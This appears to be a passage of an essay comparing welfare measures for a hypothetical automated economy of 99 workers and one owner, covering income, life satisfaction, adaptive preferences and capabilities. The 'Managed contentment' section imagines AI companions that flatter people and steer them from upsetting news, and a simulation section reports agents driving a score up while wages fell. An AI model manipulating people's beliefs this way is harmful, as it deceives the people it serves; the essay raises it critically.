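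The verdict can change if the poverty line depends on other people's incomes. European statisticians usually draw it at 60 percent of the median, and by that definition nobody is poor in any of the three states. In After without transfers the median has fallen to 10, so the line is at 6 and all 99 are above it. A line at 60 percent of average income rises from about 36 in Before to about 645 in both later states, so none of the 99 are poor in Before and all of them are poor afterwards. This is the first count on which After with transfers looks worse than Before, but only because it compares the 99 with the owner. It also treats an income of 75 as no better than an income of 10.

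A more defensible reason for the threshold to rise is that richer societies sometimes make necessities more expensive. People need a smartphone, for example, when every employer and clinic expects applicants and patients to have one. But a threshold that rises for this reason depends on what people can do with their money, so it already relies on something other than income.

### When winners actually pay

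All of this assumes that people actually receive the transfers. Korinek and Stiglitz ask when automation would be an actual Pareto improvement and when only a potential one. If redistribution costs nothing and society carries it out, any technology that raises output can make everyone better off. Without redistribution, workers who lose from automation have good reason to resist it, and Korinek and Stiglitz describe the Luddites' opposition to textile machinery as rational. If enough is lost in redistribution, it may be impossible to compensate workers fully. A sufficiently inequality-averse welfare measure will then count the technology as harmful.

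In the example society, compensation is possible even if most of the money taken from the owner is wasted. Bringing the 99 back from 10 to 50 each takes 3,960, and the owner can give up 105,435 before he is worse off than in Before, so only about 4 cents of each dollar taken from him need to reach the 99. If automation had raised output by only 10 percent while cutting the 99 to 10 each, about 87 cents of each dollar would have to reach them. Compensating people may therefore be harder early in automation, when many have lost wages and output has not risen much.

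The Pareto criterion also permits a wide range of distributions. Any payment that gives each of the 99 between 50 and 1,075 leaves nobody worse off than in Before. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that philosophical principles could narrow the range, and mention experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or reject the proposal. Players often reject a small share even though they then get nothing. Workers might do the same if they could veto automation, but they would lose that veto once nobody needed them.

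Their case for cheap redistribution depends on where the owners' gains come from. They model a machine that is a perfect substitute for a human worker. Adding one such machine raises output by what the machine produces. It also lowers the wages of all existing workers, and the owners of what workers use, such as equipment or land, gain exactly what the workers lose. The owners did nothing to earn this gain, and their equipment is already built, so a tax could reverse the gain without discouraging anyone, provided the tax office could tell old equipment from new.

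In the longer run, owners can build more equipment to go with the new machines, and in the simplest case wages then do not fall. Wages do fall if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Landowners then collect the gains, but a land tax could still pay for compensation. Natural resources' share of world income, about 5 percent by Trammell and Patel's figure, would have to grow a lot before land scarcity could absorb the gains from automation. Revenue from taxing land would grow with it.

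Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a case in which even free redistribution would not help. They offer it as one interpretation of the Great Depression. Farming became much more productive around the start of the twentieth century, and crop prices and rural incomes collapsed. Many farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities, and they stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers lost out too. More output was technically possible, but because markets worked badly, the new technology left everyone worse off, at least for a time.

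They think compensating people who lose from AI is probably affordable, and they list other ways to do it where direct transfers are not available. Shorter patents, for example, would pass innovators' profits on to consumers sooner through lower prices. They are less optimistic that innovators would agree to any of this. They note that a promise to support workers once the innovators are rich enough may not be very credible.

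### Adding leisure and longer lives

Income leaves out things that the 99 would plausibly gain from automation, above all free time. Jones and Klenow include some of these without giving up a monetary unit. They imagine a person who does not yet know whose life in a society she will live, or how long it will last. They then ask by what factor, λ, they would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make her indifferent between living there and living in country i. In the simplest version of their model,

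log λ = [(eᵢ − e) ÷ e] × uᵢ + (log cᵢ − log c) + (vᵢ − v) − ½(σᵢ² − σ²),

where e is life expectancy, c average consumption, v the value of leisure and σ² the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality. Letters with the subscript i refer to country i and the others to the United States. The remaining term, uᵢ, is the value of a year of life in country i.

French consumption per person in 2005 was 60 percent of the American level. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 for Americans, and had more equal consumption. Jones and Klenow's welfare measure adds roughly 10 percentage points for each of these differences, which brings France to 92 percent of the American level. In their detailed sample of 13 countries, the median gap between this measure and output per person was about 35 percent, so the two can differ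 greatly despite a correlation of 0.98.

Their measure uses the logarithm of consumption, so it is equivalent to Atkinson's with ε = 1 when only consumption changes. Living in After with transfers would be as good as living in Before with 56 percent more consumption. Without transfers, it would be as good as living in Before with about a fifth of one's consumption there. Longer lives and shorter hours would improve both versions of After.

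Counting leisure as a benefit is a problem if the hours are unwelcome. When a machinist loses her job, the formula counts her empty week as added leisure. McKinsey researchers, writing on VoxEU around 2019, extended the measure to count unemployment as a loss and to include technology's effects on inequality and health. They estimated that technology had added about 1 percent a year to welfare in Europe and the United States, of which 0.4 points came from outside GDP. They projected 1.5 to 2 percent a year if countries managed the transition well and concentrated on health and new products, and less if firms used AI mainly to cut labor costs. These projections predate the current generation of AI, so the direction of the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

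Jones and Klenow leave illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom out of their welfare measure. They also regard measures that count only the worst-off person as extreme.

### When rich and poor buy different things

The conclusion that After with transfers passes every income test assumes that 75 buys more than 50. That depends on prices, and automation would not change all prices in the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even if wages keep pace with the prices of machine-made goods, rich owners may bid up the price of land. They would take the best locations near city centers, and workers would live in cheaper housing farther out, with longer commutes.

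Suppose each of the 99 spends 20 of her 50 on housing and 30 on everything else. Automation triples the price of housing and halves all other prices, so her old purchases now cost 60 plus 15, or 75. Her transfer of 75 buys only what her wage of 50 used to buy. The 50 percent gain has disappeared, apart from any benefit she gets from moving to a smaller place and buying more gadgets.

The owner spends 2 percent of his budget on housing, so his cost of living falls by 45 percent. Consumer price indices generally give more weight to households that spend more. If the owner spends all his income, he accounts for 93 percent of spending in After with transfers, and such an index would show prices falling by about 38 percent. Official statistics would then show each of the 99 as almost two and a half times as rich as before, even though they could buy only what they bought before.

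If the price of housing rose slightly more than threefold, After with transfers might not be a Pareto improvement. A separate price index for people on transfers would reveal this. The same point weakens Thompson's claim that everyone could have everything, because however many apartments robots build, they cannot all be in the same neighborhood.

### The Human Utility Factor

Some researchers want to turn a welfare measure into a legal limit on automation. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, a July preprint by an independent researcher, surveys 32 sets of rules and principles for AI and finds that none contains an enforceable threshold for harm to the wider economy. The preprint proposes a score that multiplies three components:

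Human Utility Factor = Agency × Wellbeing × Economic stability.

Agency depends on how many people have access to work, whether pay reaches a living wage, and how many of the hours saved by automation people get back as useful time. Wellbeing rises with time for family and rest. Economic stability is output per person multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, relative to its starting level, with a further penalty for lost employment. The components are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero.

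This makes the score almost useless for the example society. Hardly anyone works in either later state, so employment and the score are both close to zero, whether the 99 have 75 or 10. The living-wage term counts only wages, so it leaves out transfers even when a person can live comfortably on them. Kandasamy designed the score for economies in which most people still have jobs.

The preprint also derives a minimum level of "redistribution" below which no amount of automation raises the score:

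minimum = 1 − φ(1 − G) ÷ [κδ + φ(1 − G)],

where φ is the productivity gain from full automation, G the starting Gini coefficient, κ the strength of automation's effect on inequality and δ the extent to which capital captures labor's share. Redistribution here means the fraction of freed hours that people get back for family and rest, although Kandasamy proposes to estimate it from spending on employment programs and from union coverage. It is not a tax rate.

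This threshold needs more work before anyone writes it into law. The preprint gives 0.42 for the United States, but putting its listed American values into the formula gives about 0.24. Kandasamy also claims that the threshold does not depend on how much people value free time, because Wellbeing equals 1 when there is no automation. But the threshold depends on how fast Wellbeing rises from 1, and the value people place on free time affects that rate. Differentiating the full score, with freed hours split evenly between family and rest, gives a threshold of about 0.20. The preprint puts the current American level at 0.10, which is below all three figures, so its conclusion about the United States would stand if one accepted the rest of the model.

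Kandasamy ran a simulation in which three software agents, representing government, industry and the population, learned by trial and error with the score as their only reward. In the version based on the United States, they automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week. Wellbeing more than doubled because people had so much free time, while Agency fell from about 0.95 to about 0.7. The overall score reached 1.4 to 1.7, well above the 0.9 that the formula gave as the best available under American conditions. But Kandasamy reports that wages had dropped below the living wage and people could not afford to do much with their free time. The 99 in After without transfers are in a similar position, with every working hour free and an income of 10.

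Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce the minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. This probably would not have prevented the failure, because with the preprint's listed values, Wellbeing can double only if people get back at least 37 percent of the hours that automation frees, so the agents were already well above the 24 percent that the formula requires. A minimum income that counted transfers as well as wages would protect people more directly.

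## Judging by how people feel about their lives

Some people judge societies by subjective well-being, or what people themselves report about how they feel. They would ask each of the 99 whether she enjoys her life in After. Economists can use prices to work out what she could buy with her transfers, but not how she feels. She may be lonely now that her factory has no workers, or she may have joined a choir and be happier than ever.

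Their case starts from the idea that people are the best judges of their own lives. Someone living a quiet retirement or a stressful career knows better than an official whether it is fulfilling. On this view, income matters only for what it does for people. If an extra 25 a year leaves the machinist no more satisfied and no less worried, she has gained nothing that matters. Asking her can also reveal losses that nobody thought to put in a welfare formula, such as the walk to work with a friend.

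Surveys are also useful because behavior reveals little about how other people's incomes affect us. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, explains that people who care about relative income usually make the same purchases as people who don't, because neither group can change what others earn.

### Adding up life satisfaction

The usual survey question in Britain is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. A well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on that scale for one person for one year. A program that raises 50 people from 6 to 7 for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, and officials can compare its cost per WELLBY with that of a road or a clinic.

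The wording of the survey question can affect how a society is judged. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, notes that answers to the ladder question may depend more on wealth and power than answers to a plain satisfaction question do. The same 99 people might therefore look worse off in Gallup's survey than in a British survey that asks how satisfied they are.

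The owner's gain counts for much less in WELLBYs than in dollars. His income rises a hundredfold, but his life satisfaction score can't go above 10. If each of the 99 lost a tenth of a point, they would lose 9.9 WELLBYs a year in total, and the owner's score would have to rise by nearly the whole scale to offset that.

Adding up life satisfaction scores still treats one person's rise from 8 to 9 as fully making up for another's fall from 3 to 2. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested whether the public agrees. They surveyed 300 people in the UK, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, sex and party support. Participants rated five imaginary lives. Person A loved a well-paid job and was close to friends and family, while person E was too ill to work and always lonely. The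 median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

Participants also chose between two policies. One gave everyone the same life, and the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. They knew that the policy would affect them but not which group they would be in. If they refused the unequal policy at even odds, the researchers offered it again with a smaller chance of getting the worse life.

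Suppose the unequal policy moves people from 6 to either 8 or 4. Anyone who judges policies by the total score should accept it whenever fewer than half of them lose. The median participant's answers imply that they would refuse it if a fifth of people lost but accept it if a tenth did. Participants accepted more risk for themselves. In a medical version of the same choice, the median answers imply accepting a one-in-five chance of the worse life. Across all the choices that did not involve death, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality in life satisfaction, and this aversion had no detectable connection to their politics.

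The 99 would probably react to automation differently. Suppose 70 of them enjoy their free time and rise from 6 to 8, while 29 who loved their trades fall from 6 to 4. Their average score rises by 0.8, so a count of WELLBYs favors the change, though the median participant would reject it.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated a version of Atkinson's equivalent income, using life satisfaction instead of money. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45, but participants' choices implied that the actual distribution was only as good as everyone having the same score, somewhere between 5.7 and 7.0 depending on the method. Correcting for people's tendency to give tiny probabilities too much weight reduces the gap from the average to between 0.3 and 0.74 points. These were hypothetical choices by a few hundred people, so the size of the adjustment is very uncertain, but they count against using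 a plain average.

### Whom the 99 compare themselves with

People's satisfaction with their income may depend on what others have. This differs from adaptation, in which people judge their lives against their own past rather than against other people's lives now. The machinist might get used to losing her job within a few years, a possibility a later section examines. But comparing herself with the owner could keep hurting her for as long as he is richer, and hurt more if the gap grows.

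A simple formula for comparison is

satisfaction = ln(own income) − b × ln(reference income),

where the reference income is the one people compare theirs with, and b measures how much they care. If b is 0, only their own income matters. If b is 1, only the ratio of the two incomes matters, and a raise for everyone does nothing.

When society moves from Before to After with transfers, each of the 99 gets 50 percent more income, which adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to her satisfaction. If she compares herself with the mean, her reference income rises 18-fold, which subtracts 2.89 × b. She is worse off if b exceeds about 0.14 (0.41 ÷ 2.89). If she compares herself with the median, her reference income rises by the same 50 percent as her own, so she is better off for any b below 1.

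| Reference income | Before | After with transfers | The 99 gain if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 59.5 | 1,074 | 0.14 |
| One comparison in ten with the owner, the rest with one another | 67 | 154 | 0.49 |
| Median income | 50 | 75 | 1 |
| Mean consumption, if the owner starts reinvesting 99% | 59.5 | 84 | 1.17 |

(The second row averages the logarithms of the incomes, so that the owner does not swamp everyone else.)

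In a Stratechery essay, Thompson says he thinks people feel worse off even as technology makes them richer, because they now compare themselves with a wider range of people. He grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, where taking his first flight at about ten gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. He had only a vague sense that rich people existed. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets.

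He offers no data for this, but if he is right, how we judge the example society could depend on media. With b at 0.5, the 99 gain from automation if they compare themselves only with one another, but lose slightly if one comparison in ten is with the owner.

If b is 1 and the 99 compare themselves with the median, they are exactly as satisfied with 10 each as with 75 each, because each of them has the median amount in both cases. Someone who took this version literally would see no reason to pay the transfers. If the 99 compare themselves with the mean instead, each of them gains from the transfers whatever b is, because the transfers leave the mean unchanged.

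### Does growth make countries happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but that happiness does not trend upward as incomes grow. His first evidence on trends came only from the United States (Easterlin and O'Connor 2025, *The Easterlin Paradox*). Comparison could explain both findings. Rich people would be happier because they are ahead of others, and growth would not help because the others get richer too. This explanation corresponds to a b close to 1 in the formula.

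Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the second finding in 2008, arguing that happiness rises as countries grow richer. Easterlin replied that his critics had mixed short-term changes with long-term trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers along with output, so surveys that begin in a slump will show the two rising together even if neither has much effect on the other over decades. In several formerly communist countries, surveys began only after the economy had collapsed.

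O'Connor defends Easterlin with data from up to 123 countries. Even the largest estimate he reports implies that a country would need to grow one percentage point faster each year for about a century to raise average happiness by one point. This effect is larger than it sounds, because a century of that extra growth would multiply income by 2.7, and one point out of ten is a big change in a country's average. The disagreement is over whether the effect is near that estimate or close to zero.

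Newer studies disagree about whether people in rich countries become happier as incomes grow. One described by the Economics Observatory found no significant correlation between income growth and happiness growth in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019. But *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (Financial Times, 2026) reports research that adjusted for changes in people's frame of reference by using whether they say they are doing better than in the past. That research found that satisfaction kept rising with output per person, even in countries as rich as the United States.

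If that research is right, some people who keep answering 7 feel better than they used to but have become stricter about what a 7 means. The same could happen among the 99, so flat survey scores might hide an improvement in how they feel. If comparing themselves with others actually makes people feel worse, however, that is a real loss. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines how far published findings, including those about reference income, depend on how people use such scales.

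Whether happiness rises with growth has also varied from place to place. O'Connor cites research in which growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness when inequality was stable or falling, and another study that found no improvement in happiness when inequality rose. These results are a bad sign for After with transfers, which combines very fast growth with a huge rise in inequality. They do not prove that comparison is to blame, since inequality might also reduce trust between people.

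### Neighbors and tax records

Data on individuals give more direct evidence of whether people compare their incomes with others'. Luttmer used a survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, and focused on those who were married or living with a partner. He matched their happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, to average earnings in their local area, which had about 150,000 inhabitants on average. In his simplest regression, doubling a household's income was associated with a rise in happiness of about 0.14 points, and doubling average local income with a fall of the same size (the coefficients on the logarithms of the two incomes were 0.20 and −0.20).

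Because people in rich areas might differ in other ways or face higher local prices, Luttmer predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and national pay for those jobs, leaving out pay in the area's own state. The negative effect remained when he compared areas within the same state and when he left out people who had moved. It was about as large when he followed the same people over time, though less certain statistically. His strictest test, which followed only people who had not moved, was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

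The effect was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbors. People reacted mainly to neighbors with the same level of education, and hardly to others. These patterns fit the explanation that people compare themselves with their neighbors better than an explanation based on house prices. Luttmer also found no difference in the effect between renters and owners.

Other people's wealth can also help. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes several effects of having rich neighbors. They may pay for better public services, and their success may give others hope of a higher income later, but they may also raise the cost of living. As the title suggests, the overall effect is positive for neighbors who live close by and negative for those elsewhere in the region. An owner who lived among the 99 and paid for their parks might therefore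 be better for them than one who only bid up the price of land nearby.

Hope may matter more in the automated society than in today's. *Mobile but Miserable* (2026) finds that people in places with more economic mobility report more happiness, life satisfaction and optimism, even after accounting for income inequality. In After with transfers, the 99 have almost no chance of becoming owners. If mobility itself raises satisfaction, this may make them less satisfied even if they never compare themselves with the owner.

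A more direct test comes from Norway, where tax records had long been public but became easy to search online in 2001, so people could look up a neighbor's or colleague's income. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the well-being of richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The happiness gap between them widened by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent, even though nobody's income had to change. The gaps could have widened because the rich felt better, the poor felt worse, or both, but in a society with 99 poorer people and one rich one, making incomes easier to compare would probably lower average well-being.

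None of these studies observed people living alongside an owner 1,333 times as rich as they are. Luttmer's simplest estimate corresponds to a b of about 1, but for comparisons with neighbors. If the 99 have only one another as neighbors, that b makes After with transfers about as good as Before. If the same b applied to comparisons with the mean income of the whole society, each of the 99 would feel as if her own income had dropped from 50 to about 4 while everyone else's stayed the same. That is hard to believe, because people react most to those who resemble them, and few people resemble the owner. Still, a b of only 0.14 for comparisons with the mean would make the 99 worse off, and the evidence does not rule out a b that large.

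### Should envy count?

The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 1998 that policymakers should worry about poverty, not rising incomes at the top, which harm nobody if people care only about their own consumption. He acknowledged that the argument fails for "spiteful egalitarians," who feel worse when the rich get richer. Luttmer found evidence that such feelings exist, but noted that one could still exclude them from a welfare measure on moral grounds. Excluding them has some merit, since few people think a bigot's distress at his neighbors' marriage, even if sincere, counts against the marriage.

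But excluding envy undermines the defense of this criterion that people are the best witnesses of their own lives. An official who discards the feelings he disapproves of is no longer taking people's word for how their lives are going. Envy is also hard to separate from more respectable feelings. A mother who is ashamed that she cannot give her son the kind of birthday party his classmates have is comparing herself with other parents, but she wishes them no harm.

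Someone can count the dissatisfaction caused by other people's spending without wanting to punish the rich. If one person's spending makes others less satisfied, it harms them, much as noise does. A tax on the spending reduces that harm, so it does less economic damage than economists would otherwise expect.

Such a tax would fall on a mansion but not on a factory. If the owner lived modestly and reinvested 99 percent of his income, the 99 might barely notice him. They would then gain from automation even with a b slightly above 1 (last row of the table), although the owner would be gaining more and more control over the economy. A measure of satisfaction would reflect that control only if it changed how people feel.

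### Hiding the rich

If comparison with richer people lowers satisfaction, a government could make people more satisfied by hiding the owner from them. Thompson half-jokingly welcomes space colonization because it would put the rich out of sight again. Suppose the 99 compare their incomes with the mean income of the people they can see, and b is 0.2. Hiding the owner lowers their reference income from 1,074 to 75. This raises their satisfaction as much as increasing each person's income from 75 to about 128 would, without costing the owner anything.

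People already do something similar when rich and poor live in different neighborhoods. Luttmer points out that this sorting makes felt well-being more equal, because people compare themselves with others more like themselves. Many people who dislike segregation by income would be reluctant to count this effect in its favor.

Defenders of subjective well-being can reply that secrecy has other effects, which would eventually change how people feel. Voters who do not know what the owner earns will find it harder to tax him, and the 99 would be miserable without their transfers. This reply is good but may not be enough. With b at 0.2, hiding the owner would still raise their average satisfaction unless it caused the transfers to fail in about one year out of three. Most people would want to know who owned the economy even if the risk of losing the transfers were much lower.

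Some options are less drastic than secrecy. Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to find out who has looked up their tax records, which may discourage people from snooping on friends while leaving the records open to anyone with a legitimate reason. The American Economic Association quotes Perez-Truglia as saying that transparency is not a policy lever "that is either on or off." A rule like Norway's could protect the 99 from constant comparison without hiding the owner's wealth from journalists or the tax office.

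### Managed contentment

A government that wanted high satisfaction scores could also try to raise them directly among the 99. It might give these people AI companions that flatter them, fill their evenings and steer them away from upsetting news. If this raised every score from 7 to 9, it would produce 198 WELLBYs a year, the same as if better friendships or safer streets had caused the rise. The companions might well be the cheaper way to raise the scores.

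Some of this danger comes from measurement. Cooper and colleagues warn that people's expectations of life can bias their answers, and that people may misreport their well-being to influence policy. They suggest relying on data collected outside politics, where people have less reason to exaggerate. Surveys can also include questions about purpose or loneliness, which flattery might not improve. These safeguards would detect a government that pressured people to say they were happy, but not one that actually made people happy by misleading them.

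A hedonist could say that the 99 in that last case really are well off. They enjoy their days and would be unhappier if they knew more, so it is not obvious that telling them would benefit anyone. Many thoughtful people would choose a pleasant illusion over a painful truth in some circumstances, such as on the last day of a relative's life.

But the hedonist's answer is much less attractive for a whole society, because the owner may choose what the 99 believe. If their contentment depends on the companions he supplies, it lasts only until he stops, and people who have learned to want little (an adaptive preference) may not object when he does. Defenders of subjective well-being often add that satisfaction should count only if people understand their situation. This seems right, but a satisfaction score doesn't measure whether they do. The 99 would also need real access to the facts and a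 real chance to act on them.

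## Judging by what people are able to do and be

People who go without something for long enough often stop minding. In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that the man is doing well just because he is happy.

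Counting fulfilled desires has a similar problem. Sen argues that people normally desire things because they value them, so desire is a sign of value and not its source. It is also an unreliable sign, because people tend to want what they think they have some chance of getting. Someone who sees no way out of debt has little reason to keep wishing for one. If a survey found few unmet desires among the 99 in After without transfers, the reason might be that they had given up wanting more.

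### How wants shrink

Jon Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only wants matter, the fox loses nothing when someone else gets the grapes. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for giving them to anyone else.

Elster calls the fox's new want an adaptive preference, and he distinguishes it from several changes that look similar from the outside. Suppose the machinist says, three years after leaving her job, that she doesn't mind being without it.

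| What happened | Why this is not an adaptive preference |
|---|---|
| She tried life without work and liked it better | She learned something, and would probably keep her new view if the factory reopened |
| She wanted to retire, and gave up her license so that she could not drift back | Her preference caused the lack of options |
| The owner ran a campaign to convince her that factory work is degrading | Someone else changed her preference on purpose |
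| She saw that missing the job made her miserable, and trained herself to care about other things | She changed her preference on purpose |
| She convinced herself, without evidence, that the factory would soon rehire her | She is wrong about the facts but still values the job |

Her preference is adaptive if her wish for the job faded without her noticing, because it hurt to keep wanting something she could not have. Elster expects people in this position to adapt more than they need to. They belittle what they lost instead of finding more to like in what they have, and they may end up wanting less than they could get.

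Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster doubts that rulers can usually bring this about on purpose. Subjects lower their own sights because constant frustration is unbearable. The 99 could therefore stop asking the owner for anything even if he never tried to influence them. (AI companions that talk to people every day might make deliberate influence easier than it was for the ancient rulers Elster discusses.)

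Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. On Colburn's account, they do so because their true explanation has to stay hidden from the person. Being unconscious isn't enough, since hunger and tiredness also produce wants unconsciously, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. The fox, however, can't sincerely go on calling the grapes sour once he realizes that he does so only because they are out of reach. The machinist who trained herself to care about other things knows why she changed, so her new preferences don't undermine her autonomy in this way.

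Elster's main historical case is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers in 1750 rated their lives 7 out of 10 and wanted nothing that only a factory town could offer. Their grandchildren in the town were richer but rated their lives 6, because their wants had grown more than their wealth. They would still have hated to go back. Adding up satisfaction favors the village. Comparing preferences gives no answer, because each group preferred the place where it lived.

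Elster is unhappy with both results. He thinks escaping shrunken wants can be worth some frustration, and that nobody should solve social problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers." He admits that his argument has a gap, since some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead. Automation could reverse the process, with satisfaction rising as people stop wanting a trade or a say in politics.

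Changing one's wants is sometimes the right response, though. A violinist who loses a finger may do well to learn to love teaching. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference, and accepts that changing the preference can be morally right.

### Opportunities instead of wants

Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which judges people's lives by their real opportunities. *The capability approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. Functionings are capabilities that people have realized. Two machinists may both spend Tuesday fishing, although one could return to her workshop the next day and no employer would hire the other. They have the same functioning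 that day but different capabilities, even if they enjoy the fishing equally.

Sen offers a cautious way to compare lives before deciding how much each good matters. One life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. By this rule, After with transfers is better for the 99 than After without transfers, since they have more money and everything else is the same. But the rule can't rank After with transfers against Before, because the 99 have gained money and time but lost bargaining power. To rank those two, someone has to decide which capabilities matter most.

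The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges societies by a list of ten central capabilities, including health, play, practical reason (being able to plan one's own life) and affiliation with other people. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and notes that many people through history have preferred not to grant some of the functions on her list.

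The tenth is control over one's environment, both political and material. Political control means being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Material control includes being able to own property and seek work on equal terms with others, and to form relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

The After with transfers scenario would improve several of these capabilities. The 99 have more to spend on their health, and they have time to study, play, and look after their parents. A woman whose husband used to earn most of the household's money has her own 75 and can afford to leave him, and anyone whose job is ruining their back can afford to quit.

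Control over one's environment would probably decline. The right to seek work on equal terms is of little use when almost nobody is hiring, and so is the right to buy shares in the machines when the owner already holds nearly all of them. The 99 may keep the vote, but it may give them less influence once they have lost their economic leverage.

The fair comparison is with the jobs people actually had in Before. A warehouse packer whose scanner timed her every movement had a job, but it gave her little of what Nussbaum hopes people will get from work. She might find more mutual recognition in a volunteer fire brigade than she did in the warehouse. Bargaining power is harder to replace, because the brigade has nothing the owner needs.

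Nussbaum wants every citizen to reach a threshold on each item, and does not let a surplus of one make up for a shortage of another. If the 99 fall below the threshold for political control, raising their transfers from 75 to 750 would not correct the shortfall. Sen leaves more room for trade-offs, so someone who follows him could decide that better health and more free time outweigh the loss of political control.

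### Who decides what matters

One worry about any such list is that its author will overrule everyone else. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, describes how Nussbaum uses her conversations with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They had no electricity, teachers or bus service, and did not think this was bad because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum does not treat every adjusted want as suspect. She thinks a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted sensibly, but that the women's case is different because people have a right to expect schooling but not the ability to fly.

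Under that answer, whether a preference is defective depends on what is on the list. A contented citizen's indifference to politics may be defective if the list includes political voice, but it is harmless if the list doesn't.

Nussbaum replies to the charge of paternalism that governments should provide the capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. One of the 99 could have a real say in setting the tax on machines but choose to go fishing every election day. Terlazzo accepts that this respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions. But a state can still show disrespect by officially treating some of those convictions as mistakes, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences does this. The complaint seems right but limited, because keeping elections running for people who don't care about them is much less insulting than abolishing elections because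 those people don't care.

Serene Khader, who has written on adaptive preferences, warns against treating deprived people as though they had no judgment of their own. A woman who accepts a bad bargain may have judged correctly that her other options were worse. Likewise, one of the 99 who never protests may want a say as much as ever but think protest is hopeless. According to Terlazzo, Khader also finds Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list elitist.

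The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes other ways to choose a list, including Sabina Alkire's participatory approach and Elizabeth Anderson's focus on the capabilities that people need to be equal citizens of a democracy. After with transfers would do especially badly by Anderson's standard. A participatory approach answers the charge of elitism, but if the 99 have adapted, they may leave off the items they have lost. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* raises the same problem, since the capability approach sometimes ends up judging well-being by what people desire.

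The philosopher Alison Jaggar has a different objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, she thinks Nussbaum gives too little attention to unequal power. This matters for the example society because the owner could pay for the consultations, experts and surveys that produce the list.

### Putting a price on lost work and voice

Fleurbaey and several co-authors have developed a method that relies on each person's own priorities instead of a shared list. They calculate an equivalent income for each person. (Atkinson's equivalent income combines many people's incomes into one figure, whereas this one belongs to a single person.) Let y be her income and q everything else that matters to her, such as health, work and political voice. The researcher picks a reference level q̄ for these other things, and her equivalent income y* is the amount that satisfies

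(y*, q̄) ~ (y, q),

where ~ means that she would be equally content to have either, judging by her considered preferences. These are the preferences she has when she is well informed and has thought about the matter.

If the reference is the working life and political influence that people had in Before, each of the 99 has an equivalent income of 50 in Before. In After with transfers, her equivalent income is 75 minus the most she would give up to get the old conditions back, including the old working hours. If she would give up more than 25, she is worse off than in Before.

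| Person | Would give up | Equivalent income | Compared with 50 in Before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer who hated her job | Nothing, and would want 10 extra to go back | 85 | Better |
| Clerk who misses her colleagues | 15 | 60 | Better |
| Machinist who loved her trade and her union | 35 | 40 | Worse |

This is the first criterion so far that lets one of the 99 reject After with transfers without comparing herself with the owner or having anyone tell her what to value. Because some people have now lost by this measure, a strong enough concern for the worse off can also favor Before, which it could not when only income counted. Suppose that in After with transfers, 60 of the 99 have equivalent incomes of 40, the other 39 have 80, and the owner's stays at 100,000. When inequality aversion is 1, Atkinson's formula gives about 56.7 for After with transfers and 51.5 for Before. When it is 2, the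 formula gives 50.3 and 50.5.

The choice of reference affects comparisons between people, and therefore whom a government would help first. If the reference were life without work or influence, all 99 would have an equivalent income of 75 in After with transfers, and the machinist would look no worse off than the packer. She would still be worse off than she was in Before.

Political voice is especially hard to put a price on. A single vote changes so little that few people would give up thousands a year for theirs alone, so researchers would have to ask what each person would pay for everyone to have a real say again. Nobody has practice answering that question, so the answers would probably be rough.

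### When the price itself adapts

Equivalent income works well even when people's moods adapt to their circumstances (hedonic adaptation). If the machinist's mood recovers within a few years but she would still give up 35 to have her old life back, her equivalent income stays at 40. Sen points out that someone may rank every possible basket of goods as she did last year yet get less pleasure from each.

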